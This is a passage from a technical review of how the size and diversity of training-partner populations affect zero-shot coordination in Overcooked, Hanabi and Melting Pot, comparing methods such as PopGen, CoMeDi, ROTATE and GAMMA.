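*PopGen* uses a language model to write partners as programs instead of training them. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes many short descriptions of ways to play a game, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then turns each of these into a short Python program that plays the game. The model checks recordings of the program's games against the description, and if they don't match, a stronger model suggests corrections for the next attempt. Writing a program took about eight seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner by reinforcement learning with a reward function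 from the language model.

The researchers generated populations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 distinct partner programs for one Overcooked kitchen. They filled each smaller pool to eight with copies, so an agent with one distinct partner trained with eight copies of it, and they kept total training the same. For each size, they generated five separate populations and trained one agent with each, so the results include chance variation in which partners the model wrote.

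The agent's average reward with four scripted test partners rose by 34 per cent when the training population grew from three programs to four, then levelled off. Two of the test partners loaded onions but never served soup, and the other two served soup but never fetched onions.

By contrast, every agent's worst-case score, its lowest with any test partner, was about 0 with one or two programs. The worst-case score was much higher with three or more, averaging 39 at its peak.

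A change like this has little effect on an average over four partners. If an agent's score with one of them rises from 0 to 39, its average rises by less than 10 points. In the paper's main comparison, agents trained with four programs averaged 121, but they scored 341 with one test partner and between 36 and 53 with the other three. Agents trained with four self-play partners averaged 63 despite scoring 0 with two of the four test partners. In the same comparison, the worst-case scores of agents trained with four programs also varied a lot between populations, with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 45. Some of these agents therefore probably still failed completely with at least one partner.

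The training favours worst-case performance because the agent trains more often with partners it does badly with. In a pool of eight, the hardest partner comes up eight times as often as the easiest. An agent that trained equally often with every partner might need a larger pool to reach the same worst-case score.

The researchers also report that the diversity of the population rose from 0 with one program to 0.51 with four and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence of saturation than the rewards. Diversity was measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the programs' descriptions, and such an average levels off even when every added program is different. If all distinct descriptions were equally far apart and copies counted as distance 0, a pool of eight with only four distinct members would already have 86 per cent of the diversity of a pool with eight. The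 descriptions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since the Overcooked programs followed theirs in only 63 per cent of games from new starting positions.

Self-play partners cover a game less efficiently than partners designed to differ. In another of the paper's games, two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Populations of four self-play policies covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected from four random draws. In one population, all four policies settled on the same landmark.

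The problem was worse in Overcooked. When each of 20 self-play policies played with its own copy, serving soup accounted for 0 per cent of the recorded steps in the cooking process. The policies had trained too little or too narrowly to learn to serve soup. Adding more of them would have given the agent many partners that load onions but none that serve.

### A model that learns from earlier games with its partner

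Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, tested larger numbers of partners with a different kind of agent. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that chooses its actions based on a record of its last five games with the current partner. The record starts empty and fills as they play, but the network itself does not change.

The transformer's training data came from 36 partners, most of them with an artificial preference such as avoiding dishes, and from 36 policies trained as best responses to them. Given a record of games with a partner, the transformer learned to predict what the best response to that partner would do. A simpler comparison agent learned to imitate the same best responses using only the current state of the game, without a record from which to identify its partner.

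Wang and colleagues tested both agents in Coordination Ring with ten held-out partners, playing 50 games with each. The transformer averaged 38.3 points when its data came from 36 partners, 33.7 with 24 and 29.1 with 12. The imitation agent averaged 26.2, 21.5 and 15.3. Going from 36 partners to 12 therefore lowered the transformer's score by 9.2 points (24 per cent) and the imitation agent's by 10.9 (42 per cent). Wang and colleagues conclude from the percentages that the transformer is less affected by having fewer partners. However, the losses in points were similar, and much of the difference in percentages arises because the transformer started from a higher score.

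Neither agent's scores had levelled off by 36 partners. At that point, the transformer still earned only 47 per cent of what a best response to each test partner would have earned, so it had room to improve. With three training runs per score, though, the transformer's gain from 24 to 36 partners is not statistically clear.

Removing partners also removed their data, and a second experiment suggests that the loss of data matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues kept all 36 partners but cut the recorded games with each from 250 to 200 and then 150. The transformer's score fell from 38.3 to 29.7 and then 27.4. With 12 partners and up to 250 games each, it scored 29.1. Tripling the number of partners therefore brought no improvement when there were only 150 games with each, even though the total rose from at most 3,000 games to 5,400.

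The curve from 12 to 36 partners therefore reflects both greater partner variety and more data. Separating these effects would require keeping the total number of games the same, for example by comparing 12 partners at 250 games each with 36 partners at about 83 each. The result also makes a shortage of data a more plausible explanation for what happened at N = 15 in Hanabi, although the two agents learn in very different ways.

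### Where the gains level off

In curves that start at one or two training partners, much of the improvement comes by the fourth or fifth partner. Later gains are smaller, as with the Elo ratings in Capture the Flag, and harder to distinguish from chance.

The number of partners at which the gains stop varies widely, even within one game. Results from Overcooked fall near both ends of the range. Average reward stopped rising at about four partners when a language model designed them to differ, and at somewhere between 16 and 32 training runs in Fictitious Co-Play. The comparison is rough because the kitchens and test partners were different, but it makes sense that it would take fewer partners to cover the ways of playing a game when they are designed to differ than when they differ by accident. A population size copied from one method to another could easily be several times too large or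 too small.

Including partners that can adapt may again raise the number of partners needed. Most training populations contain only partners with a fixed convention, so the agent learns to follow its partner's convention even when the partner could switch to a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds partners that can each follow some conventions but not others, which gives the agent a reason to try a better convention and see whether its partner follows.

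A game with q conventions has q kinds of fixed partner, but a partner's repertoire could be any of 2^q − 1 combinations of conventions. Four conventions give 15 possible repertoires, and ten give 1,023. An agent probably doesn't need to practise with all of them, since many call for the same behaviour. The count also depends on the researchers' choice of q, which Sriraman and colleagues have to set in advance for both methods they use to sort partners into conventions.

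The table shows the curves, along with McKee and colleagues' Overcooked results. Scores can be compared only within a row, or between rows for the same paper and test.

| Work and method | Number of partners (N) | Score | Test partners | Held fixed as N grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, Overcooked | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 199.5, 263.6, 281.1, 302.9 | Agents from other populations | Training steps per agent |
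| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 8.4, 9.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.4, 10.8 soups | One human proxy | Final agent's training steps |
| Hui and colleagues, Hanabi, ScaPT | 2, 5, 8, 15 | 6.18, 11.35, 11.39, 9.10 | 40 self-play agents | Training epochs and batch size |
| Hui and colleagues, Hanabi, MEP | 2, 5, 8, 15 | 7.08, 8.84, 10.48, 8.25 | The same 40 | The same |
| Hui and colleagues, Hanabi, TrajeDi | 2, 5, 8, 15 | 3.71, 8.38, 9.86, 9.01 | The same 40 | The same |
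| *PopGen*, Overcooked, worst case | 1 and 2; 3 to 8 | About 0; up to 39 | Four scripted partners | Total training, pool of eight |
| Wang and colleagues, Overcooked, transformer | 12, 24, 36 | 29.1, 33.7, 38.3 | Ten held-out partners | Games per partner |
| Wang and colleagues, Overcooked, imitation | 12, 24, 36 | 15.3, 21.5, 26.2 | The same ten | Games per partner |

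## Same number of partners, different kinds of partners

An added partner helps only if it behaves in ways the agent has not already practised with. Experiments that keep the number of partners constant, or nearly constant, and vary the kind of partner give a better idea of what an added partner has to contribute.

### Skill levels and network designs

Strouse and colleagues kept the number of training runs in Fictitious Co-Play at 32 and changed the partners in two ways. One variant left out the untrained and half-trained checkpoints, so the final agent trained only with finished partners. In another, the partners had different networks, with or without a memory and either 16 or 256 units wide. A third variant combined the two changes. The table shows the average number of soups per game.

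| Test partners | Standard | Finished partners only | Varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the early checkpoints lowered the score with every kind of test partner. Having too few policies cannot explain the drop with the human proxy, because the agent trained with only twelve policies, including early checkpoints, scored much higher.

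The two variants without early checkpoints give the cleanest comparison because both have 32 policies. Between them, varying the networks raised the score with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0. Varying the networks brought no improvement when the population already included early checkpoints. One explanation is that small networks and networks without a memory learn less, so they supply some of the same range of skill as early checkpoints.

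### Different partners that do the same job

Training partners need to differ in the jobs they learn as well as in skill. *PopGen* counted the jobs each agent did in one Overcooked kitchen, including loading onions, starting the pot and serving soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained with twelve policies, three from each of four runs, put no onions in the pot with any of the four test partners.

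Its training partners explain why. When self-play policies played with their own copies, 80 per cent of their recorded cooking steps were fetching onions or putting them in the pot. An agent that trains with such partners can leave the onions to them and concentrate on the soup. The agent served about three soups per game with a test partner that loaded and started the pot. When the test partner only served, neither cook loaded any onions and the team delivered nothing.

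An agent trained with four of *PopGen*'s programs changed jobs to suit its partner. With the partner that loaded and started the pot, it loaded almost no onions and served about eight soups per game. With a partner that only served, it loaded about five onions, started the pot about five times and left the serving to its partner.

The early checkpoints did not help because they came from the same onion loaders. The agent trained with all twelve policies averaged 41 points and the one trained with only the four finished policies averaged 63, but both scores varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. The self-play policies were also weak training partners, and longer training might have produced some that served soup. The experiment is good evidence that a population can leave out a whole job, but it does not show how often well-trained populations do.

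The *PopGen* experiments also show that a population can lose its intended variety before agents train with it. The experiments compared two populations of the same size, made from the same written descriptions. One contained programs, and the other contained policies trained with rewards that a language model wrote. The programs followed their descriptions in 66 per cent of games and the trained policies in 43 per cent. Agents trained with the programs scored higher than those trained with the policies in all four games tested.

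### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Instead of relying on random starts, researchers can reward partners for being different. TrajeDi, the method from *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compares whole games. In simplified form, it trains N partners to maximise:

S(π₁, π₁) + … + S(π_N, π_N) + α JSD(π₁, …, π_N)

The first terms are the partners' self-play scores, and α sets the weight of the diversity bonus. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each partner's probability distribution over games from the population's average distribution. It is 0 if all partners play alike, and 1 bit for two partners that never produce the same game, for example because one always walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

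MEP, short for Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, adds a bonus at every time step. Let π̄ be the average policy, which gives each action the average of the probabilities that the partners give it. Each partner then receives:

reward + η H(π̄)

H is entropy, which is highest when the average policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and η is a small weight (0.005 in *PopGen*'s Overcooked runs). This bonus is cheap to calculate, but it splits into two parts:

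H(π̄) = average entropy of the individual partners + JSD of their action probabilities

Suppose one cook always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy is half left and half right, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Two identical cooks who each toss a coin at every step have the same average policy, and so the same entropy. McKee and colleagues' measure, expected action variation, would be 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. MEP can therefore get part of its bonus by making partners more random instead of making them disagree.

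Even real disagreement between partners may not matter if they only do the same job in different ways. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul object in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023) that methods of this type may produce only variations of one solution.

### Rewarding partners for being incompatible

Their own method, LIPO, rewards partners for playing well with their own teammates and badly with the other partners in the population. Swapping a partner for one that behaves identically would not change the score, so two partners that score badly together must differ in a way that affects the task.

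BRDiv takes a similar approach but looks at the teammates each partner needs. It trains every partner πᵢ together with a best response βᵢ, and favours pairs of partners for which this difference is large:

S(πᵢ, βᵢ) − S(πᵢ, βⱼ)

This is how much partner i loses when its teammate has prepared for partner j instead, the same quantity that distinguished Alice's Games 1 and 2. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), which introduced BRDiv, illustrates this with a game in which teammates earn rewards by going to certain squares. An older method produced partners that differed only superficially. BRDiv's partners together headed for all the rewarded squares, and agents trained with them earned more with unseen partners.

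Both methods give partners an incentive to learn to recognise strangers and stop cooperating with them. A partner that does this earns the diversity bonus because its score with strangers is low, but it has no new convention for the agent to learn. Rahman and colleagues warn that this self-sabotage can make training harder for the agent. They also describe existing diversity measures as heuristics and consider it unclear whether maximising them makes agents more robust in general.

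CoMeDi tries to prevent the cheating. It adds partners one at a time. For each new partner π, it finds the existing partner πⱼ with which π scores highest, and then trains π to maximise:

S(π, π) − 0.25 S(π, πⱼ) + M(π, πⱼ)

M is a mixed-play score. The game starts with π and πⱼ playing together, and at a random moment a copy of π takes over from πⱼ. Only rewards after the switch count towards M. If π has been blocking the kitchen or wasting ingredients, π and its copy start from a bad position and M is low. This gives π, the new partner, an incentive to play competently even from positions it reached with πⱼ.

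*PopGen* compared several of these methods with populations of four partners (twelve checkpoints for Fictitious Co-Play). The table gives worst-case scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Training population | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Predator and prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
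| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| *PopGen* programs | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

In the landmark game, the meeting places are pure conventions, and CoMeDi's incompatible partners prepared the agent about as well as the written programs did. In foraging and in predator and prey, CoMeDi came last, below ordinary self-play partners. Incompatible partners therefore seem most useful when the difficulty is a clash of conventions. The comparison is not entirely fair to CoMeDi's partners, because the agent that trained with them used a different learning method, which included imitating the partners' own games.

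### Drawing new partners from a generative model

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing population to generate unlimited new partners. Its method, GAMMA, starts from recorded games played by trained agents or people. An encoder network compresses each game into a short list of numbers, z, which describes the partner's style. A decoder network then predicts the partner's next action from z and the game so far.

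Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder if its styles differ too much from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The penalty keeps the styles close together, so a z between two recorded styles should also produce sensible play. For every training game, GAMMA draws a new z and uses the decoder as the partner. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and may never play with exactly the same partner twice.

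Liang and colleagues built such models from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi populations. In each case, the agent trained with sampled partners did better with a human proxy than the one trained directly with the original population. The gains were largest in the two most complex kitchens. Sampling raises N from a handful to practically infinity without training any more original partners, so the benefit must come from combinations and in-between styles that the original population lacked.

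This has a limit. In one of the kitchens, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but no partner in the CoMeDi population used tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook together can spoil a pot beyond recovery. Mixed play probably discouraged tomato cooks because a copy that takes over a spoiled pot scores badly. GAMMA's data therefore had no examples of tomato soup, and the agent trained with GAMMA's partners did not learn to use tomatoes.

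The model can also generate partners of a particular kind. Given a few dozen recorded human games, GAMMA encodes them, averages the resulting values of z and samples new partners near that average. Liang and colleagues also fine-tune the two networks on these games.

### Making partners the agent still handles badly

Most of these methods finish the population before the agent starts training, so they may spend effort on partners that the agent already handles well. *ROTATE* (2025) instead alternates between adding a partner and training the agent. It trains each new partner to maximise the current agent's regret, which is how many fewer points the agent scores with that partner than the partner's best response would. It then trains the agent with a mixture of all the partners so far.

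Regret alone would again encourage sabotage. For example, a cook might earn 200 points with a teammate who keeps their distance, but freeze for the rest of the game if anyone comes close. If the agent comes close at the start and scores 0, its regret is 200. But once the cook has frozen, no teammate could score, so the agent has nothing to learn from those positions.

*ROTATE* makes two changes. It rewards new partners for scoring well with their best responses, and it measures regret and competence from positions throughout the game instead of only from the start. From the frozen position, the best possible score is 0, so the regret is also 0 and the cook loses its competence reward.

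The paper proves how much competence this buys. In the simpler version that measures only from the start, with weight λ on competence, a partner that maximises the objective scores at least this much with its best response:

[λ / (λ + 1)] × R_max + [1 / (λ + 1)] × R_min

R_max is the highest score any partner could reach with its best response, and R_min is the lowest score the current agent could get with any partner. If R_max is 200 and R_min is 0, a weight of 1 guarantees 100 points and a weight of 3 guarantees 150. The guarantee for the full version has the same form but averages over the positions that come up in training.

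A small game tests whether the changes prevent sabotage. Two players choose one of three actions in each of up to five rounds. They earn a point for matching on either of the first two actions, while the third loses them a point and ends the game. Partners that simply maximised regret from the start chose the third action almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible positions. *ROTATE*'s partners almost never chose it.

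With the same total amount of training for every method, *ROTATE*'s agent had the highest average score with held-out partners in five of six tasks (four Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game). The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can work almost independently. BRDiv did comparatively badly, which the paper attributes partly to an objective that resembles regret measured only from the start.

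The most cooperative partners were not always the best to train with. In Counter Circuit, a moderate weight on competence gave higher scores with held-out partners than a high weight, while in foraging a higher weight helped. When the agent trained only with the newest partner instead of several stored ones, its scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. One likely reason is that it forgot earlier conventions, so keeping old partners can be useful even when they no longer teach the agent anything new.

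### The most varied population did worst

The strongest evidence against behavioural diversity comes from Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*. They tried to build the most varied Overcooked population they could, using a search method called quality diversity. It divides behaviour into 1,000 cells according to how many onions and how many dishes a team picks up and how many ingredients it puts in the pot, then searches for the best-scoring team in each cell. To make the search manageable, they started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network.

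Hedayatian and colleagues compared the result with 36-agent populations from four earlier methods: Fictitious Co-Play, TrajeDi, MEP and HSP. HSP gives each agent random rewards for events such as picking up a dish, so that different agents specialise in different tasks. The researchers trained a new agent with each population, using the same learning method and three random starts, and tested it in six kitchens with held-out partners.

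| Training population | Variation in skill | Variation in tasks | Points lost when the partner changes | Score with unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |

Variation in skill is the variance of the teams' average scores. Variation in tasks is the spread in the teams' counts of each task, measured on a logarithmic scale. The new population was the most diverse of the five in tasks, and the agent trained with it scored lowest. The populations ranked in the same order on a combined measure of tasks and scores as on tasks alone.

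The researchers suggest that a population should instead help the agent learn to infer what its partner is doing, which is part of theory of mind. To test for this, they swapped the agent's partner for another training partner halfway through a game. The swap should lower the score of an agent that has adapted to its first partner, but have little effect on one that plays the same way with everyone. The quality-diversity agent did slightly better after a swap, which suggests that it mostly ignored who its partner was.

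Hedayatian and colleagues ranked the five populations by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by final score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order, was 0.7 for the points lost after a swap, 0.3 for variation in skill and −0.4 for variation in tasks.

Five populations are very few for such a comparison. Two unrelated rankings of five items correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. Much of the contrast also depends on the quality-diversity population. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.4 for the swap test and rises to 0.2 for variation in tasks.

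The swap test counts lost points, and an agent that scores well has more points to lose, so the measure may partly reflect how well the agent plays in general. The held-out partners came from a method much like HSP, which may have helped HSP rank first.

Defenders of diversity can also point out that the quality-diversity population had by far the least variation in skill (second column of the table). The other populations mixed partners from different stages of training, and Strouse and colleagues had already found that an agent does badly when all its partners are finished experts. The new population therefore differed from the others in at least two ways, and its lack of weaker partners could explain some of the poor result. The paper doesn't give the new population's size, so N may have differed as well.

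The claim that more behavioural variety always improves coordination still fails, because one clear exception is enough to refute it. McKee and colleagues' results in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation are also evidence against it. The proposal that learning to infer the partner is what matters needs better evidence than a correlation across five populations.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that modelling a partner helps. They also train their agent to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. To do this well, the agent must anticipate its partner's move. Removing only this task clearly lowered cross-play scores. However, the task also teaches the agent how the kitchen works, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with partners.

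### Predictable partners and specialists

How easy a partner is to predict may matter if the agent has to work out what that partner is doing. Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* (2024), choose partners by how well a separate network can predict their actions. They argue that an agent trained only with predictable partners will develop rigid habits, while one trained only with random partners will learn to work alone. To keep a mixture, their method groups self-play checkpoints by predictability and, when the pool is full, discards the oldest member of the largest group.

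The pool had 36 partners, the same number as the Fictitious Co-Play pool it was compared with. The table gives average rewards for both pools, including two versions of the new method.

| Kitchen and test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Predicting actions | Predicting actions and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents | 271.3 | 293.6 | 298.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, human proxy | 229.3 | 260.9 | 276.8 |
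| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 103.4 | 120.9 | 120.4 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 88.5 | 102.8 | 114.4 |

The new pools also did better than TrajeDi and MEP in most tests. But with the human proxy in Coordination Ring, MEP scored 103.9, slightly more than the version that predicted only actions.

Choosing partners by predictability also changed how skilled they were. A third of the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool were low-performing, compared with seven of the 36 in one new pool and five in the other. Agents trained with the new pools therefore spent more of their training with partners worth cooperating with. Nguyen and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, but the gain might come from the better mix of skill levels rather than from predictability. Training agents with a pool that has the same skill mix, but is chosen without regard to predictability,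 would settle which explanation is right.

In *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue that partners should also be specialists. They choose a characteristic of a game, such as which job a cook did, and define a population's diversity as how much that characteristic varies across the whole population. The population is more specialised when the characteristic varies less within each partner.

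If two cooks each load onions in half their games and serve soup in the other half, both jobs are equally common across the population, so diversity is 1 bit. But knowing which cook is playing gives the agent no information about the job that needs doing, so the mutual information between partner and job is 0. If one cook always loads and the other always serves, diversity is still 1 bit, but the partner's identity now determines the job and the mutual information is 1 bit. MEP's bonus would reward both populations equally if the cooks chose their actions in this way.

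Charakorn and colleagues found that training partners to be incompatible produces diverse specialists. But these specialists are overfitted, which makes them less useful as training partners. Mixed play, as in CoMeDi, reduces the overfitting but can make partners less specialised. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained new partners to reproduce the specialists' behaviour without their overfitting. They report that agents trained with these copies were more robust than agents trained with the originals. Since the copies were meant to keep the same variety, this is evidence that partners' quality matters independently of their diversity.

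### Larger groups of identical learners

Researchers have run a similar test in emergent communication, where neural networks invent a code to describe objects or pictures to each other, and the members of a population usually learn together. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues found in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022) that larger populations alone did not produce robust codes that generalised well.

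*On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. In its simulations, larger groups of identical learners did not reliably develop more structured codes, but larger groups did benefit when their members learned at different speeds. The parallel with Overcooked is loose, because the experiments mainly examined the code itself rather than play with an unfamiliar partner. Still, the result fits the finding that extra copies of the same kind of learner may add little.

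### Which measures of diversity predict better coordination

Measures that count different actions, routes or tasks have the weakest record. The case for using them is that they are easy to compute and that methods based on them often work. In Hedayatian and colleagues' test, the agents trained with TrajeDi and MEP populations both scored higher than the one trained with Fictitious Co-Play. But by the researchers' measure, those two populations varied less in tasks than the Fictitious Co-Play population, so task variety cannot explain the higher scores.

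Some range of skill among training partners may be essential in Overcooked, but extending that range further may help little. Removing weaker partners badly hurt performance in Strouse and colleagues' experiments. Variation in skill barely predicted the ranking of the five populations, but four of them had nearly the same variation, and the one with much less came last.

Measuring partner diversity by differences in best responses has the best theoretical support, because it counts only the variety that calls for different behaviour from the agent. BRDiv's weak results in the *ROTATE* experiments are a serious objection to this approach. However, BRDiv's partners can score well on this measure by sabotaging strangers, and *ROTATE* did better with a related measure that requires competence. *ROTATE* also created its partners in response to the agent's weaknesses, so the competence requirement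 may not account for the whole improvement.

How well the agent infers its partner's behaviour may be the best predictor, but researchers can measure it only after training the agent, so it is of little use for choosing a population in advance. Hedayatian and colleagues name a measure that does not depend on the trained agent as a goal for future work. None of these experiments varied best responses while holding constant the number of partners, their range of skill and the agent's total training. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether differences in best responses are what make an added partner worthwhile.

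## Games in which the players' interests conflict

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so an agent that scores higher with unseen co-players also raises their scores. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can score higher with unseen co-players by cooperating with those who cooperate back, protecting itself from those who don't, or exploiting those who let it. If the evaluation measures only the agent's own score, all three look like better generalisation, even though exploitation leaves the co-players worse off.

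### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Chen and colleagues used. In each round, the players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One of the players is the focal agent, which is equally likely to meet any of three co-players. The first always cooperates, the second always defects, and the third plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the focal agent's previous choice.

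The best policy against either of the first two is to defect in every round. Against tit-for-tat, the best policy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points.

An agent that doesn't know which co-player it has met can find out by defecting in the first round. If the co-player defected too, it must be the one that always defects, and the agent goes on defecting. Otherwise, the agent cooperates in the second round. Of the two remaining co-players, only tit-for-tat defects in that round, in response to the agent's earlier defection. From the third round on, the agent plays the best response to the co-player it has identified. No policy earns a higher average payoff against this mixture.

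The table shows the focal agent's total over ten rounds, with the co-player's total in brackets.

| Focal policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 (30) | 0 (50) | 30 (30) | 20.0 (36.7) |
| Always defect | 50 (0) | 10 (10) | 14 (9) | 24.7 (6.3) |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 (30) | 9 (14) | 30 (30) | 23.0 (24.7) |
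| Test and adapt | 48 (3) | 10 (10) | 31 (26) | 29.7 (13.0) |

The two policies that earn the focal agent the most also leave its co-players with the least. Switching from always cooperating to always defecting raises the agent's average by 4.7 points and lowers its co-players' average by 30.

The ranking also depends on which co-players are in the test. Without the unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 and always defecting averages 12. If the co-players that don't play tit-for-tat are split equally between cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat outscores always defecting only when about 40 per cent or more of all co-players play tit-for-tat.

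Adding training partners does not help if none of them reacts to what the agent does, because always defecting is then the best response, however many partners there are.

### Melting Pot's background populations

Melting Pot, the source of Chen and colleagues' four games, tests agents with unfamiliar co-players in many games where the players' interests conflict. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* with the example of a company that builds self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to behave well in both cases.

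Each test scenario combines a game, called the substrate, with a background population of trained agents. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, in the game for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background population only in the test. Focal players are the minority in visitor scenarios, where they have to fit in with an existing group, and the majority in resident scenarios, where they have to cope with a few newcomers. The score is the focal players' average reward.

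The designers produce background players with a particular character by rewarding them for chosen events and linking the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One of these bots plays Clean Up, a game in which players eat apples from an orchard that stops producing when a nearby river gets dirty. Players get no direct reward for cleaning the river, and the bot cleans only while others are cleaning.

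Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, and prosocial agents maximised the group's average reward. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but much worse with the background population. They had trained only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random.

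Prosocial agents scored lower overall, but according to an appendix, background players in visitor scenarios earned more on average when the visitors were prosocial. Which agents generalised better therefore depends on whose rewards are counted. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the background players' average reward but made their rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a prosocial visitor to exploit.

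*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It rescales the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can mislead. In the game Coins, all the standard agents appeared to do well because the random agent did so badly, but none had learned to cooperate.

### The public contest

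A 2023 contest invited teams to submit agents for four of these games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best of the earlier Melting Pot agents.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. The rules depended heavily on telling team-mates from strangers. In Territory: Rooms, where nine players claim walls and can break into each other's rooms, the agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the routine as a background player and hunted it once they could reach it. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became the cleaners.

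These are private conventions like those that self-play agents develop by accident. The test mixes familiar (focal) and unfamiliar (background) players but counts only the focal players' rewards, so an entry can score well by favouring its own side. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal scores often left the background players with low rewards, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. The organisers concluded that scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have discouraged such behaviour.

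*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes some of the teams' experiences, though the contest did not compare self-play with population training under controlled conditions. One team found that plain self-play worked in some games but mostly "lacked stability and generalizability". Its agents chose a persona at the start of each episode, which rewarded them for either raising or lowering the population's average reward. Adding ready-made bots from the public scenarios helped little.

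Another team trained agents for Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players plant and eat berries of different colours. It rewarded them for attacking anyone who planted a colour other than red. After some self-play, everyone planted red, and the agents forgot that attacking was worthwhile. The team added players that acted at random, so the agents again met players who planted other colours. The same narrowing of experience hurt self-play agents in Overcooked. Neither team gives scores with and without its changes.

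In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the skills behind the results. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, and the researchers used seven of these labels, including reciprocity and following conventions. Their model gives every entry an ability θ for each skill and a base rate ρ. It predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, one for each skill. The factor is θ if the scenario requires the skill and ρ if it doesn't.

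High-scoring entries had higher base rates (ρ), while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. However, this pattern partly follows from the model's structure. The model predicts a score of ρ⁷ for a scenario that requires none of the skills, so an entry that does well across the board will usually have a high ρ. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, a score of 0.4 gives a reciprocity estimate of 0.75 for an entry with a ρ of 0.90, but 0.54 for one with a ρ of 0.95. The background players' rewards are more direct evidence that the leading entries cooperated poorly.

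*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor contest, which uses language-model agents and again tests cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

### Populations with different social preferences

Training partners will behave differently if they care to different degrees about other players' rewards. Social psychologists call this preference social value orientation. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, express it as an angle θ and train each agent to maximise:

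r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

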